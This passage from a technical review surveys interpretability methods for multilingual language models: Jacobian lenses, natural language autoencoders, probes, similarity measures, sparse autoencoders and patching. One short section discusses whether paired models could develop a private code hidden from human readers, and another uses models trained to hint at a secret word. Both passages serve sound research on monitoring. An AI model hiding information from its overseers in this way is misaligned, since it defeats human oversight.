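The Jacobian lens seems to work in practice. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts on which the model had to compute a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply. The Jacobian lens recovered more of these concepts than the other lenses on all six sets, with a large lead over the logit lens on the multilingual set. The tuned lens recovered the fewest. But the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token and the Jacobian lens was worst, so the best lens for predicting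 the reply is evidently not the best one for finding the steps before it.

The method still applies a derivative to a whole activation, although derivatives are exact only for tiny changes. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the error this causes. It interprets the lens as an average over expected future readouts, which it breaks down into short-range predictions and a sparse set of concepts. The paper reports that separating the two makes the lens much better at reading out the correct intermediate concepts. For the "fleur" prompt, separating them could help distinguish the character the model is about to write from a concept it is still using.

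### Swapping one concept for another

The lens vectors also provide a way to intervene. To replace one concept with another, Gurnee and colleagues put the two lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute

> c = V⁺h
> h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Multiplying h by V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives c, the amounts of the two vectors that combine to come closest to h. The function σ swaps these amounts. If c is (4, 1), the procedure removes three units of the old concept's vector and adds three units of the new one's. The part of h perpendicular to both vectors stays the same.

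In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was asked to think of a sport and then name it, and it answered "Soccer". After the lens vector for "Soccer" was swapped with the one for "Rugby" at every position, the model answered "Rugby".

They then tested whether directions outside the lens would work equally well. To get a vector for a concept, they prompted the model with "Tell me about" and the concept's name, recorded the activation just before the reply, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into the best approximation they could build from 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The approximation accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the vector's variance.

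They scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swaps across 14 categories. Swapping along the small lens part put the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder. Swapping the original lens vectors did so in 88 per cent.

Some of this contrast is built into the method, because a lens vector is by definition a direction that makes the model produce a certain token, and the test checks whether the model produces that token. A better test used 90 questions where the swapped concept was an unspoken step towards the answer, such as identifying China before answering a question about it. Swapping the lens part changed the answer to match in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for swapping the remainder. The second figure fell to 6 per cent when the researchers also held the concept's lens coordinates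 at their original values. For these questions, later layers relied mostly on a small part of the activation that the lens can read. The larger part may still matter for other tasks.

### The Jacobian lens in other languages

When prompted in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), Sonnet 4.5 answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the Jacobian lens showed the Chinese answer, the English words "big" and "bigger", and the word "Chinese". When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the coordinates of "big" and "bigger" for those of "long" and "longer", the reply changed from 大 to 长 ("long").

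The original "fleur" experiment had no such intervention, so this is stronger evidence that the model uses the direction the English words identify. It doesn't show that this direction is specific to English, because the lens vectors for "big" and 大 may overlap considerably, in which case swapping one also changes the activation along the other. English words could also rank highly because their lens vectors tend to be longer. Before normalization, a token's score is the length of its lens vector times the length of the activation times the cosine of the angle between them, so longer vectors could put more English tokens in the top ranks even when the activation points no more towards English than towards Chinese.

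In another experiment, the model read eight passages without being told what language they were in. For a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model read the question. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

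"Spanish" appeared in the lens readings about equally often in all of these tasks, but it affected only some of them. So when tracing 花, seeing "Chinese" in the lens on the "fleur" prompt doesn't establish that the model uses the "Chinese" direction to write in Chinese. The model may use different mechanisms to continue a text in the language it is written in and to answer a question about that language. Translation could depend on either mechanism, since the model has to follow a pattern in the prompt and also find a word with the right meaning.

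A broader intervention suggests that translation needs the representations the lens picks out. At each position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens directions across a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was already likely to output. Sonnet 4.5 then translated much worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, while its performance on tasks such as judging sentiment hardly changed. The result doesn't show which part of translation failed. The model might have lost the concept, the target language or the instruction.

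Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to a model's learned weights, using transcoder features. These are sparse features trained to imitate an MLP, and each reads one direction and writes another. The direction one feature reads matched "water", "água", "eau" and the Russian fragment "вод", along with common French words such as "avec" and "dans". The direction it writes matched "eau" and fragments beginning with "ea". The feature therefore appears to combine WATER with signs of French and produce the start of the French word. Similar features covered LOVE and GAME. The one for GAME promoted the equivalent of "j", the first letter of "jeu", in Latin, Cyrillic, Japanese, Devanagari and Arabic scripts. This evidence comes from the weights alone, so how much such features contribute to any particular translation remains to be tested.

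The method for turning a direction into a list of words may also affect which language researchers see. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the Jacobian lens in two ways. It ranks all tokens by how well their lens vectors match a direction, and it approximates the direction with a small combination of lens vectors. In a ranking, "flower" and 花 can both appear near the top. A procedure that builds the combination one vector at a time might choose "flower" first, and 花 would then add little if the two vectors are similar. The resulting list would look more English than the direction is.

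The text used for the average could have a similar effect. If most of it is English, the matrix mainly describes how activations lead to English words. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed Jacobians for four open models on more varied material, including code, mathematics and Wikipedia text in English, Russian, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Swahili. Averaging these Jacobians separately for each language and reading the same activation through each average would directly test for this bias.

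### Outside reviews and the single-token limit

Anthropic invited outside researchers to review the work and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

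Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired much of the research. They regard the method as an important step for interpretability, whether or not it has anything to do with consciousness. But they question Gurnee and colleagues' estimate that about 25 concepts are active at once, because the lens counts tokens, and several tokens can describe different aspects of one object or scene. Translations make the problem worse, since "flower" and 花 would count as two concepts instead of one.

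The Jacobian lens is also limited to vectors for single tokens. This would be a serious problem in a language like Estonian, where Llama 2 splits almost every word into several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for about 12,700 common words by averaging activations from passages that stop just before the word. These "template" vectors handled words of several tokens much better than the lens did, but their readings sometimes skipped ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and the method needs a word list chosen in advance.

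### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the fixed list by having a model write its own description. An autoencoder is a system that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. Here the compressed form is a passage of ordinary text, and two language models do the work:

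- The *verbalizer* starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers give it a prompt asking for a description of a vector and insert the activation where a token's starting vector would normally go. It then writes a few short paragraphs.
- The *reconstructor* is another copy, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It receives only the description and produces a guess at the original activation.

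If h is the original activation and ĥ is the guess, the pair learns to reduce the reconstruction loss:

> loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it tries out descriptions and gets higher rewards for those that lead to better guesses. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

> 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

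where h̄ is the average activation. A system that always guessed the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the squared error was 20 to 40 per cent of what guessing the average would give.

The loss doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text while their reconstruction scores kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text. That stage alone produced a score of about 0.3 to 0.4. They also penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting behaviour.

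The descriptions can also be used to change the model's output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two resulting activations to the model's own activation. The model then switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In principle, someone could edit a description of the "fleur" activation in the same way, changing Chinese to Korean or FLOWER to MOUNTAIN, and see whether the reply changes to match.

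### Unprompted replies in Russian

Anthropic used these descriptions to investigate why early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to prompts written entirely in English. In one case, the model answered in Russian when a distressed user wrote that it was three in the morning, their mother was asleep in the next room and they were drinking vodka.

The descriptions mentioned Russian before the model had reached the word "vodka", and they suggested that the model had represented the user as a native Russian speaker writing in English. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the word does not seem to explain the choice of language.

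They counted how often the descriptions mentioned different languages in five conversations, in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model wrote anything in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The verbalizer was therefore not just adding foreign languages at random.

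Because these mentions often came before any plausible clue in the prompt, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training examples, in which a foreign-language prompt had been translated into English but the reply had not. A model trained on such pairs would learn to predict a user's "real" language from faint traces in English text. The researchers later found training data that matched this description.

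This trace led to something that people could check independently. Before reading the descriptions, it would have been hard to think of asking whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The discovery supports the explanation, but removing the faulty pairs and retraining the model would better test whether they caused the fault.

The exact timing is less certain. Gurnee and colleagues gave an automated investigator Jacobian lens readings of the same Russian conversation, taken 71 per cent of the way through the model's layers. The top 25 tokens included nothing specifically Russian before "vodka", and the investigator concluded that the model had not yet represented Russian. It scored 6.0 out of 10 on this case, compared with 9.9 for an investigator using the written descriptions. But the answer key was based on those descriptions, so the scores can't show which method was right.

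The disagreement has two plausible explanations. The lens may have missed the idea that the user is "really" a Russian speaker because no single token corresponds to it, or the verbalizer may have inferred more than the activation contained. The champagne test doesn't decide between them. It shows that the model didn't need the word "vodka" to reply in Russian, but it doesn't show at which position the model began to represent the language.

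*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a test with a known answer for Qwen3-8B, using English essays by writers from nine native-language groups. It checks whether descriptions of the model's activations reveal the writer's native language, which the model might pick up from an essay without mentioning it. Because the researchers know each writer's native language, they can distinguish a correct inference from a plausible guess.

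### False claims in the descriptions

Natural language autoencoders often confabulate, adding false details to their descriptions. For instance, a description of a text about Korean history named a historical work that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model, Haiku 4.5, check the descriptions' claims about the prompt and found that a "substantial" share were false. That share stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction of the activations improved.

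The descriptions were more reliable about a text's general theme than about details such as names and quotations, and most of their false claims were still related to the subject. A claim was also more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. So repeated mentions of Russian deserve more trust than a single surprising detail. But the researchers could check only claims about the text, and these patterns may not hold for claims about how the model represents its user.

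The reconstruction score is little help in finding individual errors. Deleting a true claim from a description usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to rely on in a single case. False claims related to the text also helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this weakness is inherent in the method. The reconstructor needs enough information to identify the activation, and a false sentence can provide it. For example, the description "a French florist is naming her stock" might lead to the right activation for the "fleur" prompt, although the prompt contains no florist.

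The rate of false claims stayed flat as reconstruction improved, which fits this argument. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore checks separately whether each claim is true of the activation, instead of treating a good reconstruction as evidence for the whole description.

The two models might also develop a private code, in which the choice or order of words carries information that a human reader can't see. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. None of these changes reduced the variance explained by much, and the reduction didn't grow as training went on. Most of the useful information therefore seems to lie in what the descriptions mean.

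The French test also shows why the language of a description is poor evidence about the language of the activation. The verbalizer writes in English because its instructions and first training examples were in English. If the reconstructor can recover nearly the same activation from a French version, the description doesn't need to be in English. The description "a Chinese word for flower comes next" would therefore not be evidence that the model had used the English word "flower".

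The verbalizer might also use little of the activation and instead reproduce the text around it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this "text inversion" and describes it as the usual objection to such methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some of it, as their descriptions sometimes quoted the prompt word for word. But the descriptions were limited to fewer than 500 tokens, and many activations came from longer texts, which the verbalizer couldn't have copied in full.

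One experiment in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* makes it less likely that verbalizers only copy words from the text. It used twelve models trained to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it, and read their activations with verbalizers trained on the original versions of those models. The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. A verbalizer couldn't have copied a word that the model never wrote, although it might have inferred the word from the hints.

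## Probes, similarity measures and sparse features

Lenses and natural language autoencoders describe an activation in words, but the language of those words may come from the method rather than the model. Probes, similarity measures and sparse autoencoders avoid this problem by looking for directions in activation space. One direction might separate prompts about flowers from other prompts, and another might separate Chinese text from French. If the same direction marks FLOWER in both languages, the model represents at least part of the meaning in a shared format.

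A toy model with invented numbers helps to show what these methods can detect. Its activations have four coordinates:

| Word | Common | Language | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fleur | 10 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
| montagne | 10 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| 花 | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 山 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The common coordinate is the same in every activation. SNOW and SEAT, two other concepts from the "fleur" prompt, have the concept values (−3, 0) and (0, −3).

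### Probes that cross languages

The weighted sum that a linear probe computes for an activation h can be written as

> score = w · h + b

The probe predicts a label, such as "about a flower", when the score is above zero. To train the probe, researchers collect activations from labelled examples and adjust w and b until the predictions match the labels. The language model doesn't change. The vector w is the direction found by training. A probe that chooses among several labels has one w for each, and a probe that predicts a quantity uses the score as its prediction.

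To test whether two languages share a direction, researchers train a probe on one language and test it on the other. Success is good evidence of a shared direction, but a probe can also fail when the direction is shared. Suppose a FLOWER probe trained only on French has w = (0, 1, 1, 0) and b = 1.5. It classifies all four French words correctly, scoring "fleur" at 1.5 and the others below zero. In Chinese, the language coordinate adds 6 to every score, so the probe labels all four words as flowers. The concept has the same direction in both languages, but the language coordinate never varied in the training data, so the probe could put weight on it without making errors in French. The probe still scores 花 highest, so a measure based on ranking would reveal the shared direction.

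Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) used a measure of this kind in *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*. They had GPT-5.1 translate about 4,000 maths competition problems from English into 20 other languages. They trained probes on one language at a time to predict how difficult each problem was for people. They scored the probes by the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, where 1 means a perfect ordering.

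In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, difficulty probes reached a correlation of 0.82 when tested on their training language and did best at around layer 30. When tested on another language, they reached 0.78 and did best at around layer 16. Using the later layers for the cross-language test lowered the correlation by 0.18, while using the earlier layers for the same-language test lowered it by only 0.01. The direction for difficulty therefore seems to be similar across languages in the middle of the network and to diverge later. In three other models, cross-language performance also peaked at an earlier layer than same-language performance. This pattern fits the semantic hub hypothesis, which holds that a model maps inputs in different languages into a shared space.

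Maths problems make transfer easier, though, because numbers and formulas stay the same in translation. Some of the transfer may depend on those symbols rather than on a shared representation of the text. Civelli and colleagues also point out that their probes don't show whether the model uses its estimate of difficulty.

Probes can transfer between languages better in one direction than in the other. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-1B to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Probes trained on English transferred better than probes trained on other languages. This may be because the model's representation space is organised mainly around English, but differences between the training sets could produce the same result.

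### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is a trained model, so it may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the activations. For example, a probe might be trained to label words as plants or non-plants. Since an activation usually identifies its word, a flexible enough probe could memorise that "fleur" and "rose" are plants, even if the language model had never grouped them together.

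Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for whether a probe is memorising labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A control task gives every word a random label and keeps that label wherever the word occurs. A coin toss might put "fleur" and "neige" in group A and "montagne" and "siège" in group B. The labels follow no pattern, so the probe has to learn them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

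Researchers tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an early English language model. The real task was to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes score nearly the same on the real task. But the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well when the labels are meaningless, so its score of 97.3 per cent is weak evidence of how ELMo represents parts of speech.

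Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which helps the probe memorise. A layer-by-layer trace based only on accuracy could therefore place the peak in the wrong layer.

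A reasonable objection to control tasks is that success on them requires information about which word is present, and that information comes from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that one kind of probe looked the least selective on control tasks, although a different test had shown it to be the most selective. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to treat an accuracy figure with caution, but it doesn't prove that the activations lack the property.

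Testing in a second language also offers some protection against memorisation, because memorised French words don't help with Chinese. The protection is weaker when the two languages share names, numbers or word fragments.

### Language identity, layer by layer

Probes can detect the language of a text almost anywhere in a network. In *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, Kim and Lee (2025) trained probes at every layer of six models to identify whether a sentence was in English, Spanish, French, German or Chinese from the activation at its last token.

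Before the first layer, accuracy was between 18 and 20 per cent, about the same as guessing. After one layer, it was between 93 and nearly 100 per cent, depending on the model. Averaged over all layers, linear probes scored between 85.5 and 96.2 per cent, though the paper also gives an overall average of 99.8 per cent, which is above that range. More flexible probes with a hidden layer did about as well in five of the models and 4.5 points better in the sixth, GPT-OSS-20B.

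Kim and Lee interpret the jump as a sign that the architecture inherently separates languages. A simpler explanation is that the last token is often a full stop, which is as uninformative as the quotation mark in the "fleur" prompt until attention brings in information from earlier words. The jump would then show only that language information has reached the last position.

They also assigned each vocabulary token to the language direction it matched best. In models with substantial Chinese training data, 16.4 per cent of the tokens assigned to the Chinese direction were Chinese, compared with 3.9 per cent in mainly English models. They conclude that the training data shapes the geometry. But a vocabulary with more Chinese tokens would produce a higher figure even if the assignments were random, so the comparison needs a baseline.

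It can also be unclear what a language probe has detected. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) describes a common concern that methods like this may not separate language from script, tokenization or subject matter. The "fleur" prompt adds another complication, because a probe trained on single-language sentences has no training examples where the input and output languages differ. If it predicted "Chinese" at the closing quotation mark, the prediction could reflect either the Chinese characters already in the prompt or the model's choice of language for the reply.

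### Comparing translated sentences

Similarity measures need no labels beyond a set of translations. Researchers run the same sentences through the model in two languages and compare the activations. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

> cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers commonly average the activations of all the tokens in a sentence to get one vector for the sentence.

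A high cosine means little without a baseline. In the toy model, "fleur" and 花 have a cosine of 0.85, but the unrelated words "fleur" and "montagne" have a cosine of 0.92. The large common coordinate gives all pairs of activations a high cosine, and the language coordinate raises it further for the two French words.

| Pair | Raw cosine | Overall mean subtracted | Each language's mean subtracted |
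|---|---|---|---|
| fleur, 花 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| fleur, 山 | 0.77 | −0.5 | 0 |
| fleur, montagne | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0 |

Real activations have the same problem, which researchers call anisotropy. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) studied 21 models and found average cosines of 0.86 to 0.99 between random activations at the layers where languages seemed to share most. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that even unrelated questions had average cosines above 0.90 in several Qwen models. Translations with a cosine of 0.9 may therefore be no more similar than any other two sentences.

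One solution is to subtract a baseline. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) defines the cosine gap for N translated sentences as

> gap = average cosine of the N translation pairs − average cosine of all N² pairs

With the four concepts in the toy model, this is 0.85 − 0.77 = 0.08.

Another solution is to measure retrieval accuracy. The researcher matches each French sentence to the Chinese sentence with the most similar activation and counts how many matches are correct translations. A component shared by all the candidates has little effect on which one ranks first. In the toy model, "fleur" retrieves 花 from the Chinese words even with raw cosines, although it would retrieve "montagne" if the candidates also included French words.

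Sentence length can distort cosines as well. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, treat each token's activation as a common vector plus random noise. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of the noise and leaves the common vector, so longer texts look more alike. For unrelated texts of m and n tokens, the expected cosine is roughly

> 1 / √((1 + r/m)(1 + r/n))

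where r is the energy of the noise divided by that of the common vector. If r is 41, as in their simulation, two unrelated texts of 10 tokens have an expected cosine of 0.20, and two texts of 100 tokens have one of 0.71. A language that needs more tokens for the same sentence could therefore appear closer to every other language.

In Mistral-7B, differences in length accounted for 23 per cent of the variation in cosine similarity between English and French translations, and 33 per cent between English and German. Mitra and Kumar extend their criticism to Wendler and colleagues' work on Llama 2, but Wendler and colleagues identified the English phase from logit lens probabilities at a single position, which involve no averaging over tokens.

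### Subtracting each language's mean

The last column of the toy table comes from a correction that Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) studied in detail in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*. They assumed that a sentence's vector is the sum of a part that depends on its language and a part that carries its meaning. Averaging the vectors of many sentences in one language should cancel most of the differences in meaning and leave the language part, which they could then subtract from each vector.

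The correction makes a large difference in recent models. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applied it to two models that process images as well as text, using 4,146 image descriptions in ten languages. The average cosine similarity between mismatched descriptions fell from 0.65 to almost exactly zero in InternVL3.5-14B, and from 0.81 to almost zero in Qwen3-VL-8B.

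The cosines of correct translations also fell, from about 0.83 to 0.66 in the first model and from 0.90 to 0.69 in the second. So the correction made translations stand out by removing a similarity that all the descriptions shared, not by bringing translations closer together. Retrieval accuracy was about 98 per cent in both models, but the translations in each set described the same image, which may have made them easier to match.

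Subtracting the mean does not remove all information about language. Libovický and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise 73 languages from the activations of multilingual BERT, an older model, and its accuracy fell only from 96.0 to 85.3 per cent after the subtraction. Real languages evidently differ by more than the fixed offset used in the toy model.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) also found that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the mean vectors representing different languages grow steadily less similar with depth and are furthest apart in layers 22 to 32. Neurons active mainly for one language cluster in layers 24 to 28. *CLaS-Bench* takes this as a sign that the early layers are language-agnostic, but Kim and Lee's probes could identify the language after one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe can detect a small, consistent difference that barely affects cosine similarity.

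Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the difference between means. They took the direction from the Japanese, Korean or Vietnamese mean to the English mean and added a little of it to InternVL's text activations in layers 14 to 27. The change was about 0.3 per cent of the activations' length, but every reply switched to English. The replies still mentioned about 54 per cent of the objects in the images, similar to the 52 per cent in the original languages.

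Applying the opposite shift in later layers brought back the original language in 70 to 100 per cent of replies. However, those replies mentioned only 8 per cent of the objects, and many of the Japanese and Vietnamese replies were garbled. The direction affects the output language, but changing it at some depths damages the content.

### Centered kernel alignment

Cosine compares one sentence with another. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole arrangement of sentences in one language with the arrangement of their translations. Put the activations for n French sentences in the rows of a matrix X and those for the Chinese translations, in the same order, in Y. Subtract each column's average. Then

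> CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is close to 1 if sentences that are near each other in French are also near each other in Chinese, and 0 if the two arrangements have nothing in common.

Rotating all the Chinese activations together doesn't change CKA, so the score can be 1 even if FLOWER has completely different directions in French and Chinese. A probe trained on French would then fail on Chinese, and later layers would have to read the concept differently in each language.

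*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared models that had each learned a single language and shared no parameters. CKA was still 0.81 between the English and French models and 0.64 between the Chinese and Arabic ones. The languages describe similar things, which may be enough to produce similar arrangements of activations. So a high CKA within one multilingual model is weak evidence that the model uses the same directions for both languages.

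Mitra and Kumar recommend CKA because sentence length hardly affects it, but it distinguished poorly between the models that Holmström and colleagues tested. Qwen3-8B, whose training data covers 119 languages and dialects, scored 0.63, while OPT-6.7B, which was trained almost entirely on English, scored 0.58. Across all 21 models, CKA had a rank correlation of only 0.14 with task performance in other languages after training on the task in English.

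One similarity measure is based on whether an activation's five nearest neighbours include activations from other languages. It had a correlation of 0.90 with the transfer of skills between languages. The correlation remained after controlling for model size and family, but training data that improves both language mixing and skill transfer could still explain it.

Holmström and colleagues also used probes to test a measure that first discards the directions in which activations vary least. They found that languages looked merged only because the measure had discarded the information that separated them. In several models, including Qwen3-8B, two directions accounted for 98 per cent of the variance at the layer where the measure found the most sharing. Probes restricted to the directions the measure kept did no better than chance at identifying the language, while probes on the discarded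 directions scored between 96 and 99 per cent.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A researcher has to choose a property before training a probe, or a set of translations before using a similarity measure. A sparse autoencoder is trained without labels. It learns sparse features by reconstructing each activation from a small number of them. Single neurons are less convenient to study than these features because they often respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a small model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

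The encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths a, and the decoder turns the list back into an activation:

> a = ReLU(W_enc(h − b) + c)
>
> ĥ = W_dec a + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which switches those features off. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets b and c to reduce

> loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (sum of the feature strengths)

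The first term is a reconstruction loss, as in natural language autoencoders. The second is the sparsity loss, which encourages the autoencoder to use few features, and λ controls its strength.

The two terms conflict, which leads the autoencoder to underestimate feature strengths. Suppose an activation needs a single feature at a strength of 5, and λ is 1. The correct strength gives a loss of 0 + 5 = 5, but a strength of 4.5 gives a lower loss of 0.25 + 4.5 = 4.75. A gated sparse autoencoder reduces this bias by deciding separately which features are on and how strong they are, and applying the sparsity penalty only to the first decision.

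### Grammatical features shared across languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, used gated autoencoders to test whether models represent grammar separately for each language. They studied Llama-3-8B, trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, designed for 23 languages. For each model, they trained an autoencoder on residual stream activations after layer 16, the middle of the network. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features, eight times the number of coordinates in the residual stream.

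The sentences came from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in which linguists have marked the grammar of every word. It covers all 23 of Aya's languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Turkish, Hindi and Vietnamese. The researchers kept the grammatical concepts that had labels in at least six languages, such as number, gender, tense and case. They then trained a linear probe for each combination of concept and language.

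The researchers used attribution patching to find the features that most affect each probe's score. This method quickly estimates the effect of an intervention by multiplying the change in a feature's strength by the rate at which the probe's score changes with that strength. For each concept and language, they listed the 32 features with the largest estimated effects and compared the lists.

The overlap between languages reached 50 per cent of the distinct features on the lists, which would be about 21 shared features for two lists of 32. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Overlap was similar in the two models, so Llama 3 seems to have developed shared grammatical features without balanced training data.

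The researchers then ablated features (switched them off) and measured how well the probes still worked. They counted a feature as multilingual if it was on the lists for at least two languages. Removing all multilingual features lowered average probe performance in Llama 3 to 61 per cent, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64 per cent, so a small set of features common to many languages accounted for most of the drop.

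This ablation shows only what the probes rely on. To test the model itself, Brinkmann and colleagues asked it to translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they steered one feature. For each concept, they chose a multilingual feature whose pattern of activity was easy to interpret and set it to a multiple of its highest normal strength. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct.

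The researchers tried to switch singular to plural, present to past, and masculine to feminine, or the reverse. They skipped the gender test for Turkish because it has no grammatical gender. To score a translation, they ran it through the unaltered model and checked whether the probe for the concept they had tried to switch gave the opposite label.

Changing a single feature often changed the translation in several languages, though not for every concept. Probes for the other concepts rarely changed their labels, so the effect was fairly specific. This is much better evidence of a shared representation than the overlapping lists, because changing the same direction affected what the model wrote in different languages.

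The method was less reliable on ordinary sentences. Some interventions failed or produced nonsense, and their strengths had to be tuned for each concept and language and were often far above normal values. A feature that pushes a translation into the past tense at an extreme strength may have a smaller or different role when the model translates normally.

### What sparse features leave out

An autoencoder never reconstructs an activation perfectly, and what it loses can differ by language. Brinkmann and colleagues replaced Llama 3's activations with reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted text. A score of 1 means no loss, and 0 means the model predicted as poorly as it did with the activations replaced by zeros. English and French both scored 0.93, Turkish 0.85 and Chinese 0.81. For the "fleur" prompt, the reconstruction would therefore be least reliable for Chinese,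 the output language.

The likely reason is that the autoencoders learned from 250 million tokens of mostly English text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that autoencoders trained this way represent cross-language patterns weakly and can miss rarer language-specific features. Missing features could also make the languages seem to share more than they do. If the dictionary has no feature for something found only in Chinese, that part of the text is either represented by features learned from English or left in the error. Repeating the comparison of feature lists with a dictionary trained on text balanced across languages would show how much the training data affects the overlap.

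Sparse features also depend on the particular autoencoder. Barez and colleagues list known problems including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed. Features can also split. One dictionary might have a single FLOWER feature, while a larger one has separate features for flowers in Chinese and in European languages. Researchers studying the same model could therefore disagree about whether the concept is shared or language-specific, depending on which dictionary they used. In feature absorption, a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature activates instead, so FLOWER might not activate on "rose".

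Sparse autoencoders are designed to find straight directions, so they may not suit information that a model represents in another shape, such as a circle. A standard autoencoder also describes one layer at a time, so it doesn't show how features in one layer produce those in the next. Cross-layer transcoders address that problem.

Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features strongly affected a probe but had no comparable effect on the model's writing. They suggest that representing a grammatical concept and producing it may be partly separate processes. Probes and similarity measures can show that information about FLOWER is present and how it is arranged, and a sparse autoencoder can supply a specific feature to change. An intervention is therefore needed to show whether the model uses any of this to write 花.

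## Testing what the reply depends on with activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model, the donor run, into another, the receiving run. If D is the donor prompt and R is the receiving prompt, a patch at layer j is

> hᵢ⁽ʲ⁾(R) ← hₖ⁽ʲ⁾(D)

where k is the position the activation comes from and i is the position it goes into. The layers after j can still bring in information from the other positions, which hold the receiving prompt's own activations, so the reply can combine elements of both prompts.

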